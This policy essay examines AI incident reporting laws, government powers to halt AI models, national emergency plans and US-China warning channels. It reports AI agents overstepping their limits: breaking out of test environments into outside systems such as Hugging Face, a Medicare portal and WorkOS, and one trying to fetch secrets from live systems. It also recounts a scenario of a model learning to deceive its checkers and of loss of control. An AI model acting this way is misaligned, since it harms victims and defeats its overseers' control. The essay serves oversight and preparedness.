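The Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act (CIRCIA) places the duty to report on the organisation that suffers an attack. Operators of critical infrastructure will have to report substantial incidents to CISA within 72 hours and ransom payments within 24 hours, but only once CISA issues its final rule. Nextgov's *CISA expects to finalize key cyber reporting rule by September* (2026) reported in July 2026 that the agency expected to issue the rule in September. *CISA Town Halls Signal Key Cyber Rule Changes Ahead* (Fein, Skeath and Leslie, 2026) reported that the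 rule was still not final on 4 September, more than two years after CISA published its draft. Companies planning around the rule should check its current status.

Requiring victims to report attacks works well when they notice them. Hugging Face could have met a 72-hour deadline because it found the intruders itself, but Services Australia could not have reported a breach it didn't know about. Requiring developers to report can fail even when the victim has noticed the attack, because the developer may not have read its logs. Each duty can therefore cover cases the other misses. If both had applied to every case in 2026, someone would have had to report earlier in several of them.

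In *Voluntary Cyber Incident Reporting*, CISA asks every organisation that suffers a cyber incident to report it without waiting for the rule, even if no law requires it. The channel to NIST and the NSA is for the developer's side of the event. In the example, the website's owner would describe the break-in to CISA, the developer would describe the agent to NIST and the NSA, and someone in government would have to recognise that both reports concern the same incident.

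### When the clock starts

All the developers' deadlines in the table start when the developer learns of the incident. In the Medicare case, OpenAI's security team had found the breach by 12 August. If the incident had qualified, the company would have had to report it by 15 August under a 72-hour rule, by 17 August under the EU code and by 27 August under California's law. It wrote to Australia on 10 September. Any of these deadlines would have saved at least two weeks, but would not have shortened the 54 days that had already passed.

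What starts the reporting deadline matters almost as much as the number of days. California gives developers 15 days from "discovering" the incident, which a company could take to mean the end of its investigation. In New York and Illinois, the deadline runs from when the developer knows enough for a "reasonable belief" that an incident has occurred. OpenAI said it delayed because it was validating the facts. That would be a weak excuse under the "reasonable belief" standard, because a company that is validating a breach usually believes there was one. All three states let developers correct a report later, so they lose little by filing early.

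A reporting deadline that starts only when a company learns of an incident also gives an advantage to a company that never searches its logs. Higher fines would make this worse, because a company that found an incident would risk a larger fine. A legislature could remove the advantage by requiring developers to keep their agents' logs for a year, search them regularly and certify that they have done so.

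Reporting deadlines are far too long to help stop an attack. At the pace of the agents at Hugging Face, an agent could take nearly 12,000 actions in 72 hours and almost 60,000 in 15 days. Only a direct call between the victim and the operator is fast enough to stop the agent. Reports to an agency help it warn other possible victims and see patterns across companies.

### The order of June 2026

The closest a government has come to switching off an AI model was on 12 June 2026, when the US Commerce Department barred Anthropic from giving any foreign national access to two new models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic had disabled both models for everyone by late that evening.

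The department used export controls, which restrict the sale of sensitive technology abroad. American export law can treat giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export, so the order could apply to people already in the country, including some of Anthropic's own staff. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that the government cited national security and that a US official confirmed the Commerce Department had sent the letter. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* calls the order an escalation in the use of export controls.

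Anthropic cut off Americans to be sure of complying, although the order didn't require it, presumably because the company had no quick way to establish every user's nationality. Greenberg Traurig advises other AI companies to consider whether they need controls for this. If Anthropic had already had them, the same order would have left the models running for American customers, so officials shouldn't count on a similar order causing a complete shutdown.

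The speed of the response is encouraging. Anthropic withdrew two of the world's most capable models from all their customers within a day of receiving a letter from one department. This was easy because Anthropic ran the models as a service and could cut off access centrally. It was also an American company with a lot to lose, and it obeyed without waiting for a court. None of these conditions would hold for an open-weight model that thousands of people had already downloaded, or for copies of a stolen model on foreign servers.

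The order also wouldn't have stopped the agent in the example. It restricted who could use the models, but an American engineer at Anthropic could apparently have continued to run tests on them. The attacks on Hugging Face and the Medicare portal both came from inside a developer and involved no customers. To stop such an agent, a government would have to order the company to end a particular test, and an export rule about foreigners is poorly suited to that.

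The shutdown also hurt defenders. Four days later, Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic’s AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* (2026) reported frustration across the cybersecurity and technology industries, where companies were hoping to use such models to find and repair weaknesses in their software. During a real attack by a rogue AI, a similar order could deprive the victims of their best tools. Hugging Face did its own investigation in July with an open-weight model, which no such order could have switched off.

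### Other powers to intervene

The European Commission has a power that is, on paper, better suited to ordering an AI switched off. Under Article 93 of the AI Act, it can require a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model from the EU market, and it can fine a provider that doesn't comply. Before using this power, the Commission may hold a structured dialogue with the provider and carry out its own evaluation of the model. These steps protect companies from hasty decisions, but they suit a product with a lasting defect better than an AI agent that is already breaking into government systems.

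The power is also limited to the EU market. If the Commission withdrew a model, Europeans would lose access, but the developer could keep running it in California. If an agent went rogue in an internal test, the Commission could use withdrawal mainly as a threat against the developer, since a company that risks losing its European customers has a strong reason to cooperate. A recall would also do little about copies of an open-weight model that people have already downloaded.

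The state laws offer even less. California's gives officials no power to stop a model, and its Attorney General can only sue for a fine. New York will forbid large developers to operate in the state without a current disclosure statement, but the penalty for not having one is $1,000 a day plus any unpaid fees. The statement must name three contacts for the company, so officials could find out whom to call in an emergency. However, the act describes these contacts as people who answer inquiries, and doesn't require them to be available at night or able to stop anything.

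Companies joined the White House accord of 29 September 2026 voluntarily, so officials couldn't use it to force a developer to stop a test. Its value in an emergency would depend on whether the people who signed it, or their successors, still felt bound by it when stopping was expensive.

In the example, the developer is still the only party that can reliably shut down the agent's program quickly. If it refused, the victim could ask a court for an injunction and the police could investigate a computer crime, but both would take time and require evidence that the developer holds.

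### Should reporting be compulsory?

To justify the law, California's legislators wrote in its findings that not all developers voluntarily provide reporting that is "consistent and sufficient", and that authorities need timely reports to respond to dangers as they emerge. The incidents of 2026 support their case, since OpenAI's openness has made it look worse than its competitors. If every developer had to report the same kinds of events, companies would no longer benefit from staying silent, and regulators could begin to compare them fairly.

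According to Brookings, a research institute in Washington, another benefit of California's approach is that it starts with transparency, so legislators can gather evidence before they decide on stricter rules. This is sensible, but it works only if the reports contain that evidence. California's law would have missed most or all of the known cases of 2026, so it will produce few reports, and legislators could easily mistake the small number for proof that nothing is going wrong.

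Most organised opposition to compulsory reporting has concerned CIRCIA, and its arguments apply only partly to AI. *CISA Reopens Comment Opportunity on Cyber Incident Reporting Requirements* (2026), from the law firm Wiley, lists the main complaints, which are that the draft rule would cover too many companies, flood CISA with trivial reports, overlap with other rules and collect sensitive information from victims. Federal News Network's *CISA revives push toward long-awaited cyber incident reporting rules* (2026) says the rule is likely to cover tens of thousands of organisations.

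A flood of reports is less likely with AI, because few companies train models of this size. Suppose, to use invented figures, that 20 developers each reported ten control incidents or near-misses a week, and an official spent three hours on each. That would take 600 hours a week, or about 15 full-time staff, which a national government can afford. The workload would be much larger if every business that uses an agent had to report, so it makes sense to start with developers and include other operators only for incidents that affect outsiders.

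Overlap is a more justified complaint. A developer that operates in the EU, California, New York and Illinois will soon have four sets of forms to file, with deadlines of one to 15 days, while its staff are trying to stop an agent. The three states have tried to reduce the problem by letting developers follow an equivalent federal rule instead, if the state has designated one. New York would still require a copy of each report, and Illinois accepts a federal scheme only if it includes independent audits. The voluntary practices set no deadline, so they could hardly count as equivalent. The complaint will remain justified until Congress passes a binding federal reporting duty.

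Reports can also help attackers, because a description of how an agent entered a ministry shows the next intruder how to get in if the ministry hasn't fixed the weakness. For this reason, all three states exempt incident reports from their public records laws. CalMatters (2025) notes that even California's legislators may receive versions from which companies have removed what they call trade secrets. The public will get only anonymous annual summaries, starting in 2027 in California, 2028 in New York and 2029 in Illinois.

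That is more secrecy than security requires. Publishing a weakness is dangerous only until somebody fixes it, which usually takes days or weeks, but the exemption has no end date. There are so few developers that anonymous summaries will either make the company easy to identify or be too vague to be useful. A better rule would keep technical details confidential until the victim has fixed the problem, then require publication of who was involved, what the agent did and how long each organisation took to respond. OpenAI has already disclosed this much and is still in business.

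Writing reports is a minor expense for companies of this size. Legal risk is the bigger concern, because a report may become evidence in a lawsuit, so lawyers will advise their clients to write as little as possible. Legislators could make it safer for companies to report candidly by barring the use of a prompt report against the company that filed it, while keeping the underlying logs available to the courts.

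### Should governments have emergency powers?

Reporting takes a developer some time and causes it some embarrassment. The power to stop a model is harder to agree on, because the developer could lose a product. Supporters of that power can point to the example, in which no official could quickly make an unwilling operator stop. This did no visible harm in 2026 because the developers stopped their agents once they understood what was happening. A company close to bankruptcy, or one that believed its rival was about to overtake it, might keep its agents running.

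The danger of abuse is just as clear. A government that can switch off a model in an evening can use that power to punish a company for its politics or to help a competitor, and can cite national security to avoid giving its reasons. The June order shows how much power officials already have without a law written for the purpose. A department sent a letter, and the customers of two models lost access before a judge had reviewed the order. Without a dedicated law, a government may still intervene by stretching export law, with fewer limits than a dedicated law would contain. Opponents of emergency powers often leave out this possibility and compare those powers with a world in which the government can't intervene.

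Competition with China is the most influential argument in Washington against reporting and shutdown rules. Opponents fear that American developers would lose months to shutdowns while Chinese developers kept working. Brookings reports that disputes over innovation, competitiveness and the reach of government had stalled the federal debate on AI rules. The objection is weak against compulsory reporting, because an incident form takes hours to complete and a training run takes months. OpenAI stopped training its main model after the Hugging Face attack without being ordered to, and that surely delayed it more than reporting the warnings of May and June would have.

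The objection is stronger against broad powers to take models off the market. Customers who lose an American model without warning will look for one that no American official can turn off, and many of the good open-weight models are Chinese. The order of June 2026 applied to every foreign customer, so it gave companies in allied countries a reason to switch to such a model. A power limited to a particular test or agent would do much less commercial damage, since customers wouldn't notice its use.

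A law could keep the power that narrow. An official could order an operator to pause a named agent or test for 72 hours on credible evidence that it was acting against outsiders. The operator would have to preserve the logs and give the victim the details needed to cancel stolen credentials. A judge would have to approve any extension, and the government would have to publish its reasons within a fixed time. Products on general sale would stay available unless the same evidence pointed to them. Under these limits, a mistaken order would interrupt a developer's testing for three days.

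## National emergency plans and contact between governments

An official with the power to stop an AI agent has to learn of the incident, recognise it as an emergency and know whom to call. Governments can prepare for this with an emergency plan. Plans for cyberattacks cover some of these needs, but according to Qazinform's *UK government raises concerns over autonomous AI agents*, the British government thinks a serious incident involving AI agents could unfold faster and spread more widely than its existing arrangements can handle.

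A year before the attack on Hugging Face, Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025) found in the RAND report *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* that governments had no common way to analyse a loss of control, and that nobody had set clear thresholds for starting an emergency response. Early warning depended on developers' own tests and monitoring, with few outside checks. They also warned that containment may fail if an AI gains control of significant resources before anyone detects it. A plan that waits for proof of a catastrophe could therefore start too late.

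### Five tests of a usable plan

An outsider can judge a government's plan by five tests:

1. One named organisation leads the response from the first hour.
2. A written trigger states when the plan starts.
3. The lead organisation has legal authority to make others act, or can reach someone who has it at any time of day.
4. Someone keeps a current list of people at AI developers and cloud providers who can stop an agent or disconnect a computer at night.
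5. The people on that list have rehearsed the plan, and the government has published what went wrong.

The hardest part of an emergency plan to write is the trigger, the condition that starts it. A trigger based on the amount of damage works badly because nobody knows that amount in the first hours. Requiring proof that an AI acted without instructions also works badly. A government could instead start the plan whenever an AI agent is attacking outsiders and no operator has confirmed within an hour that it has stopped the agent. Chatham House, a policy institute in London, wants emergency powers to start automatically under conditions set in advance, with courts and public reporting to prevent abuse.

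Some parts of a plan should stay secret, such as private phone numbers and the weaknesses of particular networks. The name of the lead body and the conditions that trigger the plan should be public, because companies and foreign governments can't use the plan without knowing them.

The table shows what published measures in four places offer on each test. A dash means that those measures leave the question open.

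| Test | United States | United Kingdom | European Union | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lead body | – | A Cabinet committee for AI policy, but no announced lead for an incident | The AI Office, for developers' reports | A national emergency system that assigns responsibilities |
| Trigger | – | Plans still in development | A definition of "serious incident" that binds developers | Four levels of severity |
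| Authority | Export controls, as in June 2026 | Under discussion | Power to restrict, withdraw or recall a model | General emergency law |
| Contacts | A voluntary reporting channel to NIST and the NSA | AISI's links with developers | Developers that report to the AI Office | Companies that register public AI services |
| Rehearsal | RAND's exercise, which included some officials | None in the October 2026 statement | – | – |

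### The United States

Wasil, Smith and colleagues (2024), in *AI Emergency Preparedness*, assessed how well the federal government could detect and handle three emergencies: an AI that escapes human control, a foreign actor that steals a powerful model's weights, and a public model that helps its users develop biological weapons. They wrote a plausible scenario for each, then asked how officials would find out, what they could do and what was missing.

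In the first story, a developer that fears being overtaken lets its newest model do much of its research. The research then goes about ten times faster. The company's own tests show that the model will soon be able to deceive the people who check it. Some employees think national security is at risk, but they don't know which official to contact or whether anyone would take them seriously.

Several of the ten recommendations would get such warnings to the government sooner. Wasil and colleagues wanted officials to interview staff at AI companies regularly, set up a hotline answered by people who would recognise an AI emergency, and station auditors inside the companies, as nuclear regulators do at power plants. They also wanted a dedicated emergency unit, written plans with triggers, regular drills and a clearer division of responsibilities. At the time, the government's National Preparedness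 Report did not cover risks from AI.

The AI Action Plan that the White House published in July 2025 called for NIST to work with industry to extend incident-response teams' standards and methods to AI, and for changes to CISA's response playbooks. Ten practices for operators and a voluntary channel for reporting control incidents followed in October 2026. California now also protects some employee whistleblowers.

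These measures mainly help security teams and companies prepare, and they don't specify who would lead a national response. During the outages of November 2026, the Homeland Security Secretary and the Director of National Intelligence each told the public what the government knew. That is normal in a crisis, but an outsider couldn't tell which of them would have been in charge if a rogue AI had caused the outages.

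The Commerce Department's order to Anthropic in June showed that one department can act within a day, but the order restricted customers and would not have stopped an internal test. Members of Congress have since proposed an "AI Kill Switch Act", according to ITPro's *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security*. RAND had published lessons from its Robot Insurgency exercise, which examined what the players wanted but did not test whether anyone would answer a call.

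### The United Kingdom

Kanishka Narayan, then a junior minister, answered a parliamentary question from February 2026 about which mechanisms coordinated the British government's preparations for loss of control of AI. His reply, *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), described AISI's research and a fund of up to £27 million for work on making AI systems behave as people intend, but named no coordinating mechanism.

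By October Narayan's post had risen to Cabinet level, and he gave a fuller answer in a written statement, *Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026). He accepted that the government must be able to find out quickly what has gone wrong, contain the danger and support the people affected. The government was developing plans for this with the NCSC, AISI and the Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport (DCMS), work he called "first steps".

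Narayan was also considering changes to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, a proposed law to protect essential services such as health, energy and drinking water. The changes might cover how organisations identify and report near-misses and reduce the risks from AI, and how others learn from an incident. The most concrete promise was to extend a programme that uses AI to look for weaknesses in government software. Its two pilots had found and dealt with 1,352 weaknesses across 18 departments.

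In a speech in west London to present the plans, Narayan cited the Medicare breach and said it seemed "likely, if not inevitable" that Britain's own defences would be breached (LBC, *AI breach of UK cyber defences ‘likely, if not inevitable’, minister warns*). The phrase includes no date or scale, so it is little help in deciding how much to spend. It is still sensible for planners to assume a breach, because a government that expects one has to prepare to recover from it.

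Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the effects of AI on society, criticised the announcement for containing "no new regulatory power, no timetable and no obligation on AI developers", according to ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards*. She added that the government was only considering a duty to report incidents, and that this duty might apply to the operators of essential services instead of the AI companies.

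Her description of the statement is accurate, since its main verbs are "consider", "explore" and "develop". The government could reasonably reply that a plan drawn up in a few weeks without the people who have to carry it out would probably fail. But the statement contained no promise to name a lead body or collect phone numbers, and neither step requires a new law or a long consultation.

### What followed in Britain

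A week later, on 19 October, the government tabled an amendment to help it find out how AI security incidents happen and prevent them from recurring. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* reports that detailed rules and a consultation with industry will come later.

Commentators disagree about how far the new clause reaches. Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, reads it as a broad power to inspect and test AI companies anywhere in the world. Miller, in *Cyber security*, describes a narrower power to gather information when an incident results from a "loss of oversight or control" of an AI agent. He objects that a company can't lose oversight it never had. Miller works for HelmGuard, a company that monitors AI agents, so he has an interest in stricter rules. In a Commons debate in late November, the MP Chi Onwurah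 asked for an example of what the clause would cover, and the minister said he might have to write to her.

On either reading, the clause would help investigators more than the people who have to stop an attack. It partly answers Polo's complaint about the lack of a new power. But according to Miller, companies would still report near-misses voluntarily, if at all. He gives the example of an agent at HelmGuard itself that tried to fetch secrets from the company's live systems before HelmGuard's defences stopped it. The event caused no incident, so the government would have had no right to ask about it.

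On 27 November the UK's Department for Work and Pensions, which pays benefits and pensions, announced disruption to its online services and later confirmed a cyberattack. Prime Minister Andy Burnham told MPs on 30 November that AI tools appeared to have enabled it, according to IBTimes UK's *DWP Cyber Attack Raises AI Threat Fears*. The government hasn't disclosed who was responsible, and nothing published suggests that an AI agent acted without instructions. The department worked with the NCSC and the Government Cyber Coordination Centre, and Burnham ordered an investigation and a rapid check of other departments' defences.

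Burnham also announced a Cabinet committee on AI, which he will chair. An AI Taskforce under Lord Vallance already reports to him. These bodies can settle disputes between departments and decide on policy, but a committee of ministers is too slow to run the first hours of a response. The coordination centre that handled the November attack seems better suited to that role, since responders often won't know at first whether a person or a rogue agent is behind an intrusion. The government should say whether the centre will lead the response to both kinds of attack.

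The Bill was still before Parliament at the end of November. It would require serious cyber incidents to be reported within 24 hours, but ministers planned only to review whether it should cover government services. The breach Narayan cited was of the Medicare statistics portal, a government website, so the Bill might not require a similar breach in Britain to be reported.

UK ministers have not decided whether they should have the power to order a shutdown. In May the Labour MP Alex Sobel proposed letting them shut down data centres or AI systems that threaten a catastrophe. Computer Weekly's *MPs propose ‘kill switch’ to shut down rogue AI systems* reports that 11 MPs supported the plan and that the government had not endorsed it. Data centres would have to install shutdown equipment and hold regular emergency exercises, and they could challenge an order in the High Court. In September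 the Liberal Democrat peer Tim Clement-Jones proposed similar powers in the House of Lords. That month, Howse (2026) reported in *UK providers face wider reporting under cyber bill* that ministers were exploring powers to restrict access to dangerous AI systems.

Sobel's plan would largely meet the tests for authority and rehearsal. It would work best at level 3, when copies are running in British data centres. At level 2, an American developer may be running the agent in California, where a British order has no force. According to the law firm Burges Salmon, the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British research organisation, has proposed a power to direct AI companies themselves during a crisis and obtain information from them. A company with offices and customers in Britain would have reason to obey, even if its computers were elsewhere.

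Parliament has also debated who should be in charge outside emergencies. The department that introduced the Bill no longer exists, and DCMS has taken over. Lord Birt wants a single Office for Cyber Resilience, because the Bill covers only 12 infrastructure sectors and leaves out much of the economy. The government has so far rejected a single regulator, according to Mondaq's *Digital Explainer*. A country can manage with several regulators in normal times, provided they all know which organisation takes over in an emergency.

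### China and the European Union

A Chinese national emergency plan released in February 2025 lists "artificial intelligence security" alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases as an area that requires monitoring and prevention. Zhang, Kodama and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*, take this as a sign that the authorities are seriously considering AI catastrophes. China's emergency law divides emergency work into four phases: prevention and preparation, monitoring for warning signs, response and rescue, and rebuilding.

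In September 2025 a national standards committee applied the same phases to generative AI, the kind of AI that produces text, images or code. Its guidelines sort security incidents into ten categories and four levels of severity, and recommend automatic monitoring of a model's inputs and outputs. They also advise companies to prepare for incidents and review their response afterwards. With a shared severity scale, a company and a ministry can quickly agree on how serious an event is.

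Zhang and colleagues point out that Chinese rules still mostly concern harmful content and ordinary security problems. They want developers to commit in advance to "frontier safety policies", which list dangerous abilities to test for, set a threshold for each, and state what safety measures the developer will take if a model crosses it. For example, a developer might promise to tighten security around a model's weights once the model can copy itself to other computers.

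Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that this proposal covers only the first two phases, and compare it to fire-resistant building codes rather than fire escapes. A country that has to remove copies of a rogue AI also needs emergency measures. The thresholds could still help responders if developers told the government when a model crossed one. Officials would then know which models might be able to spread and which companies to keep on the contact list.

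China's rules may also leave gaps in that list. Companies must register their models with regulators if their public AI services could influence opinion, so officials know who runs those models. The requirement doesn't cover models that are only being tested internally, and the worst incidents of 2026 began with such tests.

In the European Union, developers that sign the code of practice must define levels of risk based on what their models can do. At least one level must describe abilities that no current model has, and developers estimate when they will reach it, which gives the authorities time to plan. Under the code, reporting an incident is not an admission of wrongdoing, which should make companies less afraid to report early. These rules give the EU good information, and the power to recall a model gives it some authority.

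These are mainly rules for companies that develop AI models. If copies of a rogue AI were running in data centres in France, Poland and Ireland, someone would also have to coordinate three governments and the companies that own the computers. An assessor should ask the AI Office which body would do that, whether it has phone numbers for cloud providers as well as developers, and when it last practised.

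### Why contact has to be arranged in advance

An AI agent can reach a foreign computer as easily as a domestic one, but officials have no power outside their own country. The victim may be in one country, the operator in another and the hosting company in a third, and only the operator or the hosting company can stop the agent at its source.

Improvised contact can work badly even between friendly countries. In the Medicare breach, OpenAI's warning sat unread in a public Australian mailbox for about 36 hours. Such a delay would do more harm if copies of a rogue AI were spreading. If their number doubled every two days, a week spent looking for the right ministry would leave about 11 times as many to remove.

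Governments also need to have rules on sharing information in place before an attack. Telecompaper reports that the British government wants to limit international sharing under the Bill to the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of Britain, the United States, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. This protects sensitive data from hostile states, but if an agent were running on servers in Japan or Singapore, British officials would need another legal way to send technical details there.

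Allies can't take each other's help for granted. In September 2026 President Trump asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold their latest models from British testers until American laboratories had tested them, according to TechRadar's *UK cyber defenses ‘likely’ to be breached, warns AI minister*. AISI has since regained access, and Narayan says it is now testing Google's Gemini 4 Argon. But a British emergency plan that relies on AISI's knowledge of the newest models depends partly on decisions by the American government. A written agreement could at least guarantee access during an attack.

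### The channel between Washington and Beijing

On 25 September 2026, after a summit between Presidents Trump and Xi Jinping, the White House announced a "bilateral communication channel for SI incidents". *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), a ChinaTechNews article, reports that China confirmed the channel the next day in almost the same words, but with "AI" in place of "SI". The two countries also agreed to hold a separate dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, which would meet by November, according to *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026).

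Seven weeks later, the two governments still had to work out the details. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on 11 November that talks in Shenzhen would aim to set up a direct channel for the governments to alert each other to serious incidents, according to Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary*. Trump and Xi were due to discuss it there on 18 and 19 November. Officials who plan to rely on the channel should check what that meeting settled and whether anyone has sent a test message since.

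Stephen Wu, who runs an investment fund, told the news agency AFP that the real questions were whether the text defines an "incident" and "who sits at each end" (The Straits Times, *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*). Both affect whether the channel can work on the first night of an incident. If only leaders' offices can use it, a message about stolen passwords will pass through several people who don't understand it. A technical centre staffed at all hours could act on the message at once, and a second line could connect the people who can promise not to retaliate.

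The American agencies' term "control incident" would be too narrow a definition of what to report, because it excludes hijacked agents. It would be safer for the two governments to report any harmful action by an AI system that starts in one country and reaches important systems in the other, whoever ordered it and even if they don't yet agree on the cause.

Kyle Chan of Brookings considers an arms control treaty for AI very unlikely for the foreseeable future, according to The Straits Times. A warning channel requires much less of both governments, since neither has to slow down its developers or admit inspectors. It could survive a dispute over trade or chips that would end treaty talks, though either government can choose not to answer.

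### Agreements drafted before a crisis

Chatham House argues that governments in a crisis usually adapt existing arrangements and rarely invent new ones. It recommends "off-the-shelf" agreements, which officials draft in calm times and sign when events create the political will. Its main example is the 2016 Kigali amendment to the Montreal Protocol, the treaty that protects the ozone layer. The amendment phases down a group of refrigerant gases, and American officials had a draft ready years before countries agreed to it.

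A draft of this kind needs a fixed core that sets out the main obligations and how to enforce them, plus optional parts that officials can adapt to the actual crisis. It should rely on existing institutions. An agreement on rogue AI might require each country to warn the others, preserve logs and let hosting companies disconnect machines at a foreign government's request. Governments could leave the most contentious questions, such as who pays, until they adopt the agreement.

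The Montreal example supports preparing agreements for the months after a crisis more than it supports plans for the first hours. Refrigerant gases do their damage over decades, so countries had time to sign an amendment, but an AI agent can do its damage before ministers meet. Chatham House focuses mainly on rules for after a crisis, and it accepts that whether any draft is used will depend on political will at the time. For the first hours, it recommends private channels between decision-makers and rapid-response teams of technical experts from allied countries. It suggests that the international network of AI safety institutes could host these teams, because the institutes already test models together and have agreements with developers.

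These teams would help allies share scarce expertise, but they would do less in a crisis between the United States and China, because Beijing would have little reason to trust a team drawn from America's allies. Chatham House's account of the response to the 2017 WannaCry attack, in which malicious software spread through computers worldwide, suggests that technical experts in different countries could instead keep talking outside normal diplomacy. American and Chinese specialists who had already shared information about minor incidents would find it easier to deal with a major one.

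### Would a rival believe that it was an accident?

Christopher LaRoche, a researcher quoted in The Straits Times, considers a hotline a step in the right direction. But he says it is unclear how either government would assure the other that "a deliberate attack was not underway" if AI agents from one country got into the other's sensitive infrastructure. A government that had attacked deliberately would also claim an accident. The players in RAND's exercise wanted opposite responses to a Chinese attack and a rogue AI, so mistaking one for the other could be disastrous.

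The timing of a message can make it more credible. Suppose, using invented figures, that Chinese officials think any American AI agent in their power grid is 90% likely to be there on purpose. They find one, and only then does Washington say it was an accident. They expect Washington to say this in 95% of real accidents and 80% of deliberate attacks, so the message raises their estimate of the chance of an accident only from 10% to about 12%.

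Now suppose Washington warns them before they have noticed anything and names the computers the agent entered. An attacker would rarely give away its own operation, so they judge such a warning 5% likely after a deliberate attack and 60% likely after an accident. The probability they assign to an accident then rises to 57%. They would still be far from certain, but would have good reason to wait before retaliating.

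A government can send an early warning only if it knows about the agent. In the Medicare case, OpenAI waited about a month before telling Australia. If the victim had been a Chinese ministry and OpenAI had told the US government equally late, Chinese investigators would have had a month to find the agent's traces and draw their own conclusions. How quickly one government can warn another therefore depends on how quickly developers report to their own government, and American law still leaves many of those reports voluntary.

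Governments also have reasons to keep quiet. An early warning reveals a weakness in the rival's grid, which the rival will then repair, and shows that the sender's companies have lost control of their agents. Intelligence agencies may object if they were using the same weakness. A government that really had attacked might even send a false warning about one part of its operation to protect the rest. The receiver would have to allow for that, so the 5% in the example is a guess, and a suspicious official could easily double it. At 10%, the official's belief in an accident would rise only to 40%.

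Independent evidence would help more than assurances. Narayan says the British government will explore how special hardware could let outsiders verify claims about how companies develop and run AI systems. Such hardware might one day show which agent ran on which computers, and with what instructions, without revealing the model. Until it exists, a government could invite the other government's experts to read the agent's logs, though few developers would want Chinese or American officials reading their records.

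Joint investigations have a mixed history. In December 2024, Britain and the EU jointly blamed Russia for a cyber threat, which Chatham House describes as a strong political signal, but they were allies agreeing about a rival. The origin of COVID-19 remained in dispute because evidence was missing, and the dispute fed conspiracy theories. The cause of an AI incident could also remain in dispute if the logs were incomplete.

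The two governments can build some credibility before they need it by using the channel for small cases. If the United States reports a dozen near-misses over two years and Chinese technicians confirm each one, China will have more reason to believe the thirteenth report than if the channel had never been used. Too many accidents would reduce credibility, because a country whose AI agents break in every month will seem either careless or dishonest.

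A government that doubts a warning's explanation can still use its technical details. If the message lists the stolen passwords and the addresses the agent connects from, the government's engineers can cancel the passwords and block the addresses. They can also check within minutes whether the passwords are real, which gives their superiors initial evidence that doesn't depend on trusting the sender.

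## Protecting essential services before an attack

A hospital or water company must rely on its own preparations in the first minutes of an attack, because no government can help that quickly. Most of these preparations are no-regret measures, which work whoever the attacker is.

WorkOS, a company that provides tools for software developers, responded to a break-in by an AI agent in 2026 as it would have to any intruder, by taking its internal tools off the internet and replacing credentials. According to Help Net Security's *ARTEX goes from pentesting tool to attacker staple in three months* (2026), a researcher's agent had left its isolated test environment and broken into one of WorkOS's internal sales applications. The researcher was using ARTEX, a free program that directs AI agents through a break-in, which criminals and spies had been using since August. After AISI's own agents overstepped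 their limits, the institute likewise found that human review and good security practice had been critical to limiting the damage, according to ICAEW's *Cyber roundup*.

### What works only against people

Some defences depend on the attacker being human. Brett Leatherman, head of the FBI's cyber division, says every adversary depends on "people, structure, tools, and money" (MeriTalk, *FBI Releases New Cyber Strategy*). The FBI arrests the people it can reach and seizes the money and computers of the rest. Another official described the aim as making would-be attackers afraid (Combs, 2026, *FBI working with private sector and US allies*). If an AI agent attacks without human direction, the FBI can still seize the computers it uses, but the agent doesn't fear arrest. It may not want money either, in which case paying a ransom wouldn't end the attack.

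Deterrence is unreliable even against people. In August 2025 Leatherman described a kind of "mutually assured destruction" between the United States and Iran in cyberspace. The following March, after war had broken out, hackers linked to Iran attacked American water and energy sites.

A rogue AI may also attack many places at once. In Small Wars Journal's *The Gathering AI Storm and Challenge to Stability* (2026), the retired US Army officer George Franco points out that American disaster relief relies on unaffected regions sending help, which may not be possible if every region is in trouble. Specialist firms that clean up after computer break-ins may also get more requests than they can handle. If a firm has five teams and ten clients need one on the same night, half of them will have to wait.

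### The warnings of 2026

In June 2026, the Five Eyes intelligence agencies jointly warned that AI models capable of attacks that could overwhelm governments and businesses were only months away (reported by Regan in *AI could breach government and business defenses in months*). They urged leaders to invest in defences, replace old systems, fix faulty software and limit access to critical systems.

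Attackers did adopt AI tools within months. ARTEX appeared in July, and on 30 November CISA announced that it had responded to numerous incidents involving ARTEX and similar tools. The victims were federal agencies, state and local governments, and operators of critical infrastructure. CISA's *Defending Against Malicious Use of Agentic Offensive Frameworks* (2026) describes tools that use AI agents to automate stages of an attack. A person still sets the goal, so these attacks are misuse. As MeriTalk points out, CISA didn't say how many incidents there were or name the federal agencies. Its alert therefore doesn't establish that the tools have overwhelmed anyone's defences.

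CISA states that the tools change neither the attackers' methods nor the weaknesses they exploit. What has changed is the speed of the attacks and the number of organisations that attackers can target. Its advice is therefore mostly familiar. It asks organisations to do the following immediately:

- take systems off the internet where possible, install security updates promptly and divide networks into separate parts
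- require logins that resist phishing, and give each account only the access it needs
- keep logs in a separate, protected system, and watch for bursts of activity, unusual outgoing traffic and disabled security tools
- rehearse the response, preserve evidence quickly and name staff who may carry out containment steps that managers have already approved and tested

On the same day, the FBI launched Countershift, a 90-day campaign of guidance for companies and public bodies. MeriTalk's *FBI Launches 90-Day Countershift Cyber Defense Campaign* lists six topics, one of which is keeping essential services running during an attack and checking that systems are safe before restoring them. CISA's alert hardly covers this topic. Harry Thomas, co-founder of the security firm Frenos, said the government was late (Zurier, 2026, *US agencies issue guidance on agentic offensive frameworks*). If the FBI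 sees the same attack at three companies, he wants a fourth to hear about it in time to act.

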